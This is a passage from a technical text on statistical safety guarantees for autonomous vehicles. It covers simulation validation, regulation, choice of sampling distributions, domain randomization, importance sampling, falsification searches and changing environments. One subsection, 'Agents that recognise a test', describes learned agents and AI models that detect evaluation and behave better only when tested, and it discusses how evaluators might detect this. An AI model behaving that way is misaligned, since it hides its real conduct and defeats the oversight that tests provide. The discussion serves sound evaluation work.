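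The regulation sets no numerical threshold for agreement between simulation and reality. Manufacturers choose the measures and the tolerance, then justify the tolerance for the purpose of the test. The Commission chose a general framework because driving systems and simulators vary widely. A single threshold would make little sense for both a car park and a motorway, but without one, the quality of the evidence depends heavily on which measures the manufacturer picks.

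A simulator can correlate closely with reality and still have a serious error. The simulator that caps needed gaps at 40 metres would have a correlation of 0.98 with reality if an engineer ran the same situations in both, yet it would approve a 40-metre gap that fails in 1.8% of real runs. Comparing passes and failures at that gap in 200 paired runs would have a 97.5% chance of revealing at least one missed failure. The regulation also allows manufacturers to validate the models of the environment, the sensors and the vehicle separately, which may not show how errors in one model affect the others.

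After approval, manufacturers must report every year on safety-relevant events and show that performance in traffic is consistent with the earlier assessment. These reports can draw on far more real runs than any test programme, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the part on simulation unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for that use.

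The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, combines simulation with track tests, road tests and monitoring after deployment. An earlier UN regulation, on systems that assist a human driver, has an annex on the credibility of simulated tests.

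### Agents that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that the controller follows the same rule in a test as in use. A controller that keeps a fixed following gap does, but a learned agent may detect signs that a situation is artificial and behave differently. Suppose a driving agent recognises the simulator in 90% of runs and never fails in those, but fails 5% of the time when it does not detect a simulation. Its violation probability is then 0.5% in the simulator and 5% on the road, even if the simulated brakes, sensors and traffic are perfect. A million simulated runs would estimate the 0.5% very precisely. Paired runs on a test track might not reveal the difference, because the agent could recognise the track too.

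The output of AI models sometimes mentions that they are being tested, which makes their test results harder to interpret. Suppose a new model misbehaves less often than an older one in the same test, but its output more often mentions that it is being tested. The test result doesn't show whether the new model behaves better in general or only when it classifies a scenario as a test.

An evaluator can try to separate these explanations by varying how real the situation appears. If the new model misbehaves more often when the situation looks real, its good behaviour was at least partly a response to the test. If its behaviour stays the same, the evaluator learns less, because telling a model that a situation is real may not change whether it treats it as real, and its statements about being tested may not match what affects its actions. Monitoring ordinary use, where the agent's situation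 is real, would give more direct evidence, as would tests built from recorded work that the agent cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

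## Choosing a sampling distribution for unknown operating conditions

An engineer with a perfect simulator still has to decide how often it generates icy roads. Weather records may be enough to set that frequency for one city, but often nobody knows where a vehicle will be driven or how its owners will use it. V, the probability of violation, then depends on a distribution the engineer chose, so it partly expresses epistemic uncertainty.

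### A uniform distribution is also an assumption

Engineers who know only the range of a quantity often give it a uniform distribution, so that equal parts of the range get equal probability. The resulting probabilities depend on which quantity they make uniform, so this choice isn't neutral. Suppose the friction coefficient between tyres and road lies somewhere between 0.1, as on ice, and 0.9, as on dry asphalt. If friction is uniform, values below 0.2 have a probability of 12.5%. But braking distance is proportional to the inverse of friction, so an engineer could just as reasonably make the inverse uniform, between 1.1 and 10. Friction below 0.2 then has a probability of 56%.

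The guarantee depends on whether friction or its inverse is assumed to be uniform. Suppose the needed following gap is 5 metres divided by the friction, so it ranges from 5.6 to 50 metres. A gap of 46.3 metres fails in 1% of runs if friction is uniform and in 8.3% if its inverse is uniform. The principle of maximum entropy, a common rule for choosing a distribution with as few assumptions as possible, gives a uniform distribution for whichever of the two quantities the engineer starts from, so it doesn't settle the choice.

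An engineer who can't decide between the two distributions can cover both. The density-ratio bound M between them is 9, so sampling from one and allowing for the other takes 4,143 runs instead of 459. Applying the rule of Madhusudanarao and Singh, which samples in proportion to the higher of the two densities at each friction value, lowers M to 1.5 and the number of runs to 689. The result covers only these two distributions and their mixtures, and someone else might prefer a different one.

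### When the uniform distribution is the worst case

If the distribution of operating conditions is unrestricted, a design's failure probability can take any value from 0 to 1. Bai, Tempo and Fu point out in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* that the probability is 0 if the distribution includes only conditions where the design works, and 1 if it includes only conditions where the design fails.

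Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, found a set of distributions for which the uniform one is the worst case. They had manufactured parts in mind, such as a capacitor with a nominal value of 50 microfarads that may come out anywhere between 30 and 70. They assume that:

- the uncertain parameters are independent and have known ranges,
- deviations above and below the nominal value are equally likely,
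- large deviations are no more likely than small ones.

The set of parameter values that meet the requirement must also be convex and symmetric about the nominal point. Under these conditions, no permitted distribution gives a higher failure probability than the uniform one, so a guarantee obtained by sampling uniformly holds for every permitted distribution.

The one-parameter case shows why. Any density that is symmetric about the nominal value and never increases with distance from it is a mixture of uniform distributions over ranges of different widths centered on that value, so it is enough to find the worst range. If the system tolerates deviations up to some limit, the widest range is the worst because it puts the most probability beyond that limit.

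The theorem can justify wider tolerances than a strict worst-case analysis. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, give an example with 12 uncertain coefficients, where classical theory guarantees stability only for deviations below 0.021. For deviations of up to 0.03, they estimate that the system remains stable with at least 99.9% probability under every permitted distribution.

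Bai and colleagues object that the set of acceptable parameter values is generally neither convex nor symmetric. Lagoa and Barmish's own survey includes a circuit for which the uniform distribution is not the worst case. The probability that its output voltage stays within the limit is 69% when its two capacitors vary uniformly over their full ranges, but 48.6% when they vary over much narrower ranges around their nominal values. Sampling the full ranges makes the circuit look more reliable because many of the failures lie close to the nominal values.

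The following gap isn't symmetric either, since only low friction can make it too short. Here we can use an extension of the theorem, which requires only that an acceptable case stays acceptable when any parameter moves back towards its nominal value. The following gap meets this requirement because a gap that is long enough at a friction of 0.2 is also long enough at 0.3.

The assumptions about the distribution are harder to defend for roads. With a nominal friction of 0.5, no permitted distribution can put more than 12.5% of its probability below 0.2, but in a northern winter friction can easily be that low more often. Unlike a production line, weather has no nominal value that it tends to stay close to. Independence is also doubtful. If a run fails only when friction and brake strength are both in the worst tenth of their ranges, uniform and independent sampling gives a failure probability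 of 1%. If cold weather causes both problems together, the probability can reach 10%.

Bai and colleagues offer two justifications that avoid these conditions. The first concerns the volume of the set of failing parameter values, but they concede that the worst-case distribution is then whichever one defines "volume". Volume in terms of friction differs from volume in terms of its inverse, so this doesn't settle which distribution to use. The second is that uniform sampling needs the fewest samples to get close to the worst value of a function that changes at a limited rate. This is a good reason to search uniformly, but it doesn't show how often each condition occurs, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

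### What an average over conditions hides

Suppose the engineer has settled on a mix of conditions. If condition k makes up a share w_k of the runs and the design fails in a fraction V_k of them, then

V = Σ w_k·V_k

If ice makes up 1% of the mix, a vehicle that fails on every icy run and never fails anywhere else has a V of 1%. A 1% limit on V therefore gives no protection to someone who lives in an icy valley. In general, an overall limit ε only limits V_k to ε/w_k, so the guarantee is weakest for the rarest conditions.

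Lowering ε for the whole mix is a wasteful way to limit failures on ice. To limit them to 1%, the engineer has to lower ε to 0.01%, which takes 46,050 runs, about 460 of them on ice. Sampling 459 icy runs directly would establish the same limit.

### Four responses and their cost

Suppose the vehicle may meet dry, wet and icy roads in unknown proportions, and the engineer can collect runs in each condition. All figures below use a risk level of 1% and an overall confidence of 99%.

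**A separate guarantee for each condition.** The vehicle keeps a different gap on each type of road. β is split equally among the three guarantees, so each needs 568 runs, or 1,704 in total. The vehicle can keep short gaps on dry roads, but only if it recognises the condition. With the earlier distributions, a gap of 46 metres fails in 1% of dry runs and a gap of 92 metres fails in 1% of wet runs. If the sensors misclassify 5% of wet roads as dry, the failure rate on wet roads rises to about 1.45%.

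**The worst case over conditions.** A single gap that has to work on all three types of road takes 459 runs on each, or 1,377 in total. β does not need to be divided among the conditions, because the gap misses the target only if it is too short for the most demanding one. An engineer who already knows that ice is the most demanding can sample ice alone. For more complicated designs, drawing equally from K separate conditions gives M = K, and the speed-dependent gap needs about 1,990 runs for three conditions. Lost performance can be a much bigger drawback than the extra runs. Even if ice is excluded, the vehicle would have to keep a gap of 92 metres on dry roads, where 46 would do.

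**Robustness to the mixing weights.** The failure rate of a mix is never higher than that of its worst condition, so the worst-case guarantee already covers every possible mix. Fewer runs are enough only if the engineer can limit the possible mixes. For example, if wet roads make up at most 40% of runs and icy roads at most 5%, sampling in the best proportions gives M = 1.45, and 666 runs are enough. But this again limits only the average failure rate, and up to 20% of icy runs could fail.

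**A declared operating domain.** The manufacturer excludes ice, and the vehicle checks for it and doesn't drive when it finds any. Without the check, the exclusion would change only who is blamed for failures on ice. To show that the vehicle drives and fails in at most 1% of runs in any condition, the engineer needs 528 dry runs, 528 wet runs and 528 icy runs in which the check always works. This is more than the worst-case approach requires, but the icy runs test only the sensors, and the vehicle doesn't have to keep an icy-road gap in summer. If ice never makes up more than 5% of runs, missing a tenth of it adds at most half a percentage point to the failure rate, and 44 icy tests without a miss would show with 99% confidence that the check misses no more than a tenth.

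| Response | What the 1% limit covers | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One assumed mix | The average over that mix | 459 |
| Separate gap per condition | Each condition | 1,704 |
| One gap for all conditions | Each condition and every mix | 1,377 |
| One gap, limited mixes | Every permitted mix | 666 |
| Ice excluded by a check | Dry and wet roads, and undetected ice | 1,056, plus 528 tests of the check |

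The per-condition approaches require many more runs as the number of conditions grows. Five factors with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, and 459 runs for each combination add up to about 470,000. Each condition is also a reference class that could be divided further. For example, a 1% limit for icy roads still allows a higher rate on black ice.

An operating domain has a different weakness. The vehicle has to check whether it is still inside the domain, and that check has to work before the vehicle is in trouble. A car that detects ice halfway round a bend has already left its domain. The check also has to detect conditions that nobody listed. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proposes learning such a check from recorded data, so that a robot stops when its dynamics have changed too much for it to act reliably. The guarantee doesn't require the engineer to know the size or form of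 the change.

### Domain randomization

Robotics engineers often respond to unknown conditions by training on as many conditions as possible. In domain randomization, they randomly vary the simulator's parameters, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range covered in training. The standard reference is *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017), which cites earlier uses of the idea, including a robot that learned to pivot a tool under randomized friction.

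Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate objects on a table, using only simulated images. Each image had random lighting, a random camera position and random textures, with up to ten other objects as distractions. The textures were crude, unrealistic patterns. On real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot using the network picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

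Accuracy fell considerably when the training images used fewer than 1,000 textures. When they contained no distracting objects, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

#### When a randomized controller transfers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the simulator as a set of possible worlds and assume that the real one is among them. Training finds the controller with the best average reward over the set. They compare its total reward over H steps in the real world with that of the best controller for that world. If the set is finite, the gap grows at most roughly in proportion to √H, so the gap per step shrinks towards zero as H grows. The controller needs memory so that it can adapt to whichever world it is in, and the result can fail in worlds where some states are very hard to reach.

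The proof uses the same arithmetic as the icy-road example. If some controller loses at most C in each of K equally likely worlds, the controller with the lowest average loss also loses at most C on average. But its entire loss could fall in one world, where it could be as high as K·C. For an infinite set of worlds, the probability of drawing one close to the real world replaces 1/K. A wider range is more likely to include the real world, but it also lowers that probability and weakens the bound. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticises how quickly such bounds grow with the number of simulators, and instead fits the distribution to data recorded on the real system.

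Randomization can also fail when the real system is just outside the set of simulators. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real system, yet the trained controller breaks a safety limit when deployed. Training favours a higher-reward action that is unsafe in the real system, whatever weights the simulators are given.

More exact results exist for linear-quadratic control, in which the system is linear and the controller minimises a quadratic cost of errors and effort. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three controller designs for an unknown system estimated from N experiments. One treats the estimate as exact, one minimises the cost for the worst system in a confidence region around the estimate, and one minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly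 from that region.

With enough data, the randomized design's excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N, which is optimal up to a constant factor. The region has to shrink as data accumulate because the bound includes a term for the variance of the randomization. The bound proved for the worst-case design is somewhat weaker.

In simulations, randomization looked most useful when data were scarce, because it stabilised a system after fewer experiments than designing the controller for the estimated system alone. Fujinami and colleagues couldn't prove this advantage, because a controller designed for systems sampled from a wide region might do very badly near the real system and well elsewhere. They also assume that the real system is linear, whereas robotics engineers often use randomization because their model has the wrong form.

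*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard training method finds the controller that performs best on average across the sampled systems, if those systems are similar enough. The proof requires that the matrices describing any two systems differ by at most about two millionths, and often by much less. Training may well succeed over wider ranges, but the proof doesn't cover them.

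These results don't carry over directly to violation probabilities. In linear-quadratic control, an unstable system has infinite cost, so the average cost is infinite if a small share of the sampled systems is unstable. Minimising the average therefore rules out almost all instability. A violation counts only as 1, so certain failure in 1% of conditions raises the average violation probability by one percentage point.

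### Training on one distribution and certifying on another

An engineer can judge a training distribution by the controller it produces. Tobin and colleagues' textures didn't resemble any real table, and this did no harm. In a guarantee, however, the distribution is part of the claim, and widening it doesn't make the claim more cautious. If friction is uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, the gap of 46.3 metres fails in 1% of runs. Extending the range to 1.7, a level of grip that ordinary tyres don't reach, improves the certificate by lowering the failure rate to 0.5%, but the vehicle is just as dangerous on ice as before.

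An engineer can train the controller on whatever scenarios work best, then test the finished controller on fresh scenarios from a distribution stated in the certificate. Reporting a separate limit for each operating condition is even more useful, because customers can then weight the conditions themselves.

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a system operates outside the range of conditions its guarantee relies on. The system is a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. For each decision, the software adds random noise to the network's output to create several candidate movements and selects one. A separate predictor then estimates whether that movement would involve excessive force, and the robot acts only if the estimate is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold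 on held-out decisions, aiming for at most 5% of executed movements to be unsafe.

The calibration data used noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20. Within that range, the 5% limit held in 86% of random splits of the data, and the median rate of unsafe movements was 2.7%. At a noise level of 0.25, the limit held in only 34% of splits, and the median rate was 8.7%. The robot also acted on 84% of decisions, up from 78%, so the mechanism meant to stop it in risky situations stopped it less often even though the risk was higher.

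Even the 86% needs some explanation, because this kind of calibration controls an average over calibration sets and doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold in every split. It also limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions, a 5% limit on that share allows up to 6.4% of the executed movements to be unsafe, although Singh and colleagues state the limit as 5%.

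An average over tasks can also hide poor results on individual tasks. In a larger run from the same study, with a single threshold for ten tasks, the limit held in 94% of splits overall but in only 71% for the ketchup-handling task. Giving each task its own threshold raised the lowest figure for any task to 93%, but the robot acted on 74% of decisions instead of 80%. Each task needed at least 19 calibration decisions, the smallest N for which 1/(N+1) is at most 5%. A two-layer guarantee with 99% confidence would need 90 per task, even if none of those decisions was unsafe.

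The guarantee had little margin at the edge of the calibrated range. The median rate of unsafe movements was 4.4% at a noise level of 0.20, 5.4% at 0.21 and 11.2% at 0.30. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating on a slightly wider range than the robot will use. The noise level is a software setting, so the program could also check the operating domain without a sensor by rejecting any value above 0.20.

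## Rare failures: importance sampling and falsification

A following gap that fails in 1% of runs would be useless on a real road, where an acceptable failure rate is closer to one in a million. Certifying that rate by plain sampling, with β also at one in a million, takes 13.8 million runs even for a single gap. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 simulated runs of a commercial truck's planning software took 26 hours on one rented machine. At that speed, 13.8 million runs would take 21 years. Renting more machines would shorten that time, but the runs would still cost about $220,000.

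Almost all of these runs would be uneventful, so testers often generate dangerous cases on purpose. The scenario theorem still holds if a simulator makes emergency stops a thousand times more common than they are on the road. But it then bounds the violation probability in the simulator, which the engineer has to convert into a rate for the road.

### Correcting the bound for a design

Let p(x) be the probability of case x in deployment and q(x) its probability under the skewed distribution. Suppose that every case in which the design fails is at least k times as probable under q as under p. Adding up the failing cases gives

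V_q = Σ q(x) ≥ k·Σ p(x) = k·V_p

so V_p is at most V_q/k. With k = 10, a 1% bound under the skewed distribution becomes 0.1% in deployment, and 459 runs do the work of 4,603. This is a density-ratio bound that only has to hold where the design fails. It couldn't hold everywhere, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

For example, an engineer can certify a gap for dry roads by sampling wet ones. Under the earlier distributions, a needed gap of x metres is ½e^(x/20) times as probable on a wet road as on a dry one, so k is at least 10 for any gap above 60 metres. The largest gap needed in 459 wet runs averages 134 metres. At that gap, k is about 400, and the 1% limit for wet roads becomes 0.0025% for dry ones. Showing the same limit by sampling dry roads directly would take roughly 190,000 runs.

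This works because a fixed gap always fails in the same kind of run, one that needs a long gap. In most design problems, the engineer has to choose q before knowing where the design will fail. Suppose an engineer designs the speed-dependent gap a + b·v from a sample where motorway runs are common and town runs are half as common as in deployment. If the rule fails only in town, k is ½ and the 1% bound becomes 2%.

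### Skewing the sample before the design exists

One solution is to enlarge every disturbance, which doesn't require knowing where the failures are. Nemirovski and Shapiro proposed this in *Scenario Approximations of Chance Constraints* (2004), aiming for a number of scenarios that depends on the logarithm of 1/ε instead of 1/ε. In Nemirovski's later version (*On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, 2012), the number doesn't depend on ε at all. The engineer draws disturbances from a Gaussian distribution and multiplies them by a factor that depends on ε, which is about 8.6 when ε is one in a million. If the design withstands the amplified disturbances with probability at least 75%, it violates its requirement under the real ones with probability at most ε.

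Suppose the needed gap follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The engineer now has to certify a risk level of only 25%, which takes 49 amplified draws at a β of one in a million. However, the largest gap among the 49 draws averages 116 metres, when 44 would be enough. Plain sampling with 13.8 million runs would give about 47 metres.

The method also needs the set of safe outcomes to be convex and the requirement to be affine in the disturbance, so that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. The real disturbances may have any distribution that the Gaussian convexly dominates, meaning that no convex function has a higher average under the real distribution than under the Gaussian. For example, a Gaussian with variance π/2 dominates every zero-mean disturbance between −1 and 1. The guarantee therefore covers many distributions, but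 a vehicle whose response comes from a neural network will rarely meet the convexity and affine conditions.

Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, instead find a set C that contains the failures of every design worth considering, and sample only from C. The risk level within C is then ε divided by the probability of C. Suppose the engineer knows that one run in 100,000 needs a gap of more than 100 metres. A gap that fails at most once in a million runs must be longer than 100 metres, so it can fail only in those runs, which make up C. It may fail in 10% of them, and certifying that level takes 132 runs sampled from C.

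An engineer who can't generate such runs directly has to simulate about 13.2 million ordinary ones and discard those that don't qualify, which saves almost no simulation. Discarding them still shortens the optimization, because the time to solve a scenario program grows faster than the number of scenarios. In an example with 15 variables and an ε of 0.1%, Blanchet and colleagues needed about 2,000 scenarios in the optimization instead of more than 200,000. The exact bound for convex programs would lower both figures, reducing the larger one to about 38,000.

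Their method is for heavy tails, where the probability of a large value falls as a power of its size. If the probability of needing more than x metres is proportional to 1/x³, an engineer who sets the boundary of C at half the ideal distance makes C only eight times as probable, however small ε is. With an exponential tail, the same mistake can raise the probability of C from one in a million to one in a thousand. The method also requires the engineer to calculate C from the structure of the constraints.

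Another approach scales the design instead of changing the samples. On dry roads, doubling a gap squares its violation probability, so the engineer can certify a gap at a violation probability of 0.1% and then double it to reach one in a million. This takes 13,809 runs instead of 13.8 million, but the gap averages 202 metres instead of 170.

*Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many other constraints and distributions. The engineer samples for a risk level of ε^(1/s^α) instead of ε, where s is the scaling factor and α is the tail index (1 for exponential tails, 2 for Gaussian ones). In the paper's example, with Gaussian tails, ε = 0.1% and s = 1.2, the number of samples falls from 11,211 to 1,359. With the exact formula for a single gap, it falls from 4,603 to 556.

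An earlier paper, *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2024), tightens the constraint limits by a factor s. For a control problem with an ε of 0.001%, the ordinary scenario program produced no solution within an hour, while the scaled program with s = 1.2 took about 65 seconds. The scaled program's controllers violated the requirements less often than the target allowed, but used more control effort.

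These reductions in sample size depend on the tail continuing in the same way beyond the data. Suppose in one dry run in 100,000 the car ahead hits an obstacle and stops dead, so the gap needed is about 250 metres. A sample of 13,809 runs has an 87% chance of containing no such run. The doubled gap of about 200 metres then fails ten times as often as the target allows. Choi and colleagues' assumptions permit this because they concern only the limit of ever larger disturbances, and their theorem likewise applies only in the limit as ε goes to zero. Even in that limit, V may exceed ε by any fixed factor. Plain sampling needs no such assumption, and 13.8 million runs would contain about 138 of these stops.

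### Estimating the failure rate of a finished controller

Once the controller is fixed, its failures no longer move, and the engineer can estimate V directly. Importance sampling draws N runs from a skewed distribution q and gives each failure a weight:

estimate of V = (1/N) × sum over failing runs of p(x)/q(x)

A failure that is a thousand times as likely under q as under p counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any q that can produce every failure, because each failure x appears with probability q(x) and contributes p(x)/q(x), and the product of the two is p(x).

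How much the engineer saves depends on the variance of the weights. With plain sampling, the relative standard error is √((1−V)/(N·V)), so estimating a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes 100 million runs. With importance sampling, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × (Σ p(x)²/q(x) − V²)

where the sum is over failing cases. It is zero if q is the deployment distribution restricted to failures, since every weight then equals V. But an engineer who could compute those weights would already know V.

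A rough approximation of this ideal distribution can be enough. A gap of 138 metres fails in one dry run in a million. If the engineer draws needed gaps from an exponential distribution with a mean of 148 metres instead of 10, 39% of the draws are failures, and about 1,850 draws give the same 10% precision.

The cross-entropy method finds such a distribution step by step. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, use this version:

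1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, and draw a batch of runs from the current one.
2. Treat the most dangerous runs, such as the worst tenth, as provisional failures. If the worst tenth all failed, use every real failure instead.
3. Adjust the parameters to make the provisional failures more probable, weighting each by p(x)/q(x), and draw a new batch.
4. After several rounds, fix the distribution, draw a final batch and compute the weighted estimate.

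In the gap example, the worst tenth of dry runs need more than 23 metres, and an exponential distribution fitted to them has a mean of 33 metres. The next two rounds raise the mean to 86 and then to 148 metres, ignoring sampling error.

Splitting, also called subset simulation, divides the path to failure into nested levels. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as turning one rare probability into a product of more common ones. On dry roads, a tenth of runs need more than 23 metres, a tenth of those need more than 46, and so on up to the sixth level, at 138 metres, which has a probability of 0.1⁶. At each level, the simulator copies the runs that have reached it, varies them at random, and keeps those that stay beyond it. If the 1,000 runs at each level were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of about 23%, and plain simulation would need 18.5 million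 runs to match it. Copies of the same run resemble each other, so the real error is larger.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes importance sampling or splitting as essential when every run executes the vehicle's real software, because millions of such runs take too long even on a computing cluster.

### Speed-ups in driving experiments

O'Kelly and colleagues tested a complete driving system, including its neural networks, in simulated highway traffic. They trained models of human drivers on recorded traffic and used the cross-entropy method to vary those drivers' behaviour and the vehicles' starting positions. The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. Importance sampling does not correct errors in p, the distribution of ordinary traffic, so, as they point out, the estimated probability means something only if the data are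 good enough to estimate p.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The surrounding cars in their simulator drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments they make a hostile manoeuvre with a learned probability. Most moments of driving contain no danger, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data, which left only 0.7% of the time steps in one test problem. In a two-lane highway test, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, making it about 2,100 times faster. The speed-up was similar at a simulated German roundabout and ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times overall.

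The vehicle crashed in 0.3% of the skewed runs but in only 0.000016% of the normal ones, so an unweighted rate would have been about 20,000 times too high.

More recent work tries to better represent the skewed distribution. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a reversible neural network that converts simple random numbers into simulated outcomes. Applying the skewed distribution to these numbers improved estimates in simulations of autonomous racing and of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

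### An estimate that misses a failure mode

One version of Feng and colleagues' sampler underestimated the crash rate. It learned from runs that it had generated itself, and the way it skewed them changed as it learned. Generating the training runs with a fixed rule solved the problem. Feng and colleagues could detect the error because they had simulated 234 million normal runs for comparison, which contained only about 37 crashes. An engineer who uses importance sampling to avoid simulating that many runs does not have these results to check against.

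Suppose that in deployment a vehicle brakes too late behind a stopping car in one run in a million, and fails to detect a lorry against a bright sky in one run in 100,000. The engineer knows only about the late braking. Under the skewed distribution, the vehicle brakes too late in half of all runs, but it misses the lorry in only one run in ten million, a hundred times less often than in deployment.

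The engineer draws 10,000 runs. About 5,000 are braking failures with a weight of 0.000002 each, so the estimate is one in a million, with a reported standard error of 1%. The true rate is 11 in a million. In 99.9% of such experiments, no lorry failure appears, and the results give no sign of the omission. In the remaining 0.1%, a single lorry failure with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 1%. The estimate is right on average only because these rare, large overestimates balance the frequent underestimates.

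The reported error is too small because the engineer calculates it from the weights that appeared in the sample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points to concentration inequalities, such as Hoeffding's, that give valid guarantees for weighted estimates with a finite number of runs, but these require a limit on the largest weight that could appear. If the engineer draws a tenth of the runs from the unskewed deployment distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 15 percentage points to the estimate at 99% confidence. If the engineer could prove that no failure has a weight above 0.000002, the margin would be 3 in 100 million. The reliability of a rare-event estimate therefore depends on how well the engineer can show that the sampler covers every kind of failure.

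Cross-entropy and splitting can miss the lorry too. If a simple family of distributions fits the braking failures well, the cross-entropy method may concentrate on them and never generate a lorry. Splitting relies on near misses, but a vehicle that doesn't detect the lorry may drive normally until the collision.

High dimensions make the weights unusable even when q is much wider than p. Nemirovski gives the example of 100 independent Gaussian disturbances, each amplified ninefold. The original and amplified distributions then barely overlap, so a sample from one contains practically no cases typical of the other. The amplification method still gives a valid bound because it relies on convexity, not weights, but it doesn't show whether the failure probability is one in a million or far smaller.

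### Searching for a failure

Falsification uses an optimizer to look for a scenario that makes the controller fail, for example by minimising the distance to the nearest vehicle. Because it does not try to estimate a probability, the search can move toward any scenario that looks closer to failure, and it needs to find only one that fails.

Warner and colleagues compared two such searches with plain sampling on the truck's planner. In the test, a car cuts in front of the truck while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to choose the noise, with penalties for improbable noise and for runs that end without a collision. The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its noise patterns.

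| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The zero means, with 99% confidence, that the planner fails in less than 0.23% of runs under the assumed noise. The other two figures measure how well the searches had learned to cause collisions, and Warner and colleagues did not reweight them to estimate a probability. None of the three is a crash rate for the road. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. The diffusion method found more varied failures, and the noise that caused them was much more probable.

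Finding a collision proves that the simulated system can crash, but not always that the controller is at fault. In four of the nine collisions from the diffusion method, the truck would at some point have had to brake harder than it could to avoid the crash. The other five were planner failures, which engineers can study and fix.

An unsuccessful search proves much less. While tuning adaptive stress testing, Warner and colleagues found that, with the same planner, it caused collisions in 96% of 300 runs at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and in 3% at a rate about three times higher. With a slightly safer planner, the badly tuned search might have found no collisions, and the result would have looked like evidence that the planner was safe.

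To get a probability from a search that found no failures, the engineer has to bound what it could have missed. If the search begins from 459 random draws from the deployment distribution and none of them fails, those draws support the usual 1% limit. The thousands of later steps don't lower it, because the optimizer chose them. A fine enough grid of tests, like the grid of speeds earlier, can also prove safety, but only with few variables. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that falsification often scales poorly and relies on a few hand-picked variables. Such a search can't find failures that depend on anything else.

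### Whether a failed search belongs in a safety argument

A search that finds no fault is some evidence of safety if the same search usually finds faults when they exist. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a controller has a serious fault, and that the search would find it 90% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance of a fault is 9%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. Excluding searches from the safety argument would ignore this difference and give developers less reason to look for failures that random testing almost never reaches.

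Nobody knows a search's detection rate for faults that nobody has thought of. The engineer can plant known faults in the software and count how many the search finds. If it finds all 20 planted faults, its detection rate for faults of that kind is at least 79% with 99% confidence. But the people who planted them might not have thought of the lorry against the bright sky. The developer also chooses the search and its settings, and has an incentive to stop improving a search that finds nothing.

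Success counts can also mislead. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. It cites an analysis of the Carla Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark, that found it counted many failures that were not the tested vehicle's fault and missed some types of accident.

The objections show that a search that finds no failures cannot establish a failure probability, but it can still be evidence about particular hazards. A developer can state which hazards the search covered, how many runs it used and how many planted faults it found. Any claim about the failure rate should rest on a separate random sample of the final controller, or on a weighted estimate with a justified limit on the weights. If the developer can do only 100,000 random runs and none fails, those runs support an upper limit on the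 failure rate of about 46 in a million at 99% confidence, however many searches also found no failures.

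## Environments that change over time

Even a large random sample describes the roads only as they were during recording. By the time a vehicle relies on the result, its tyres have worn, winter may have arrived, and a software update may have changed how the cars ahead brake.

Under gradual drift, as when brake pads wear or a sensor slowly degrades, each day's runs closely resemble the previous day's. An abrupt change, such as a hardware fault or a new speed limit, can make the previous day's runs useless. In a recurring cycle, such as the seasons or the daily rush hour, earlier conditions return. All these changes would happen whatever gap the vehicle kept. They also differ from correlation, in which neighbouring runs resemble each other but the distribution can stay the same.

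### Why more data can hurt

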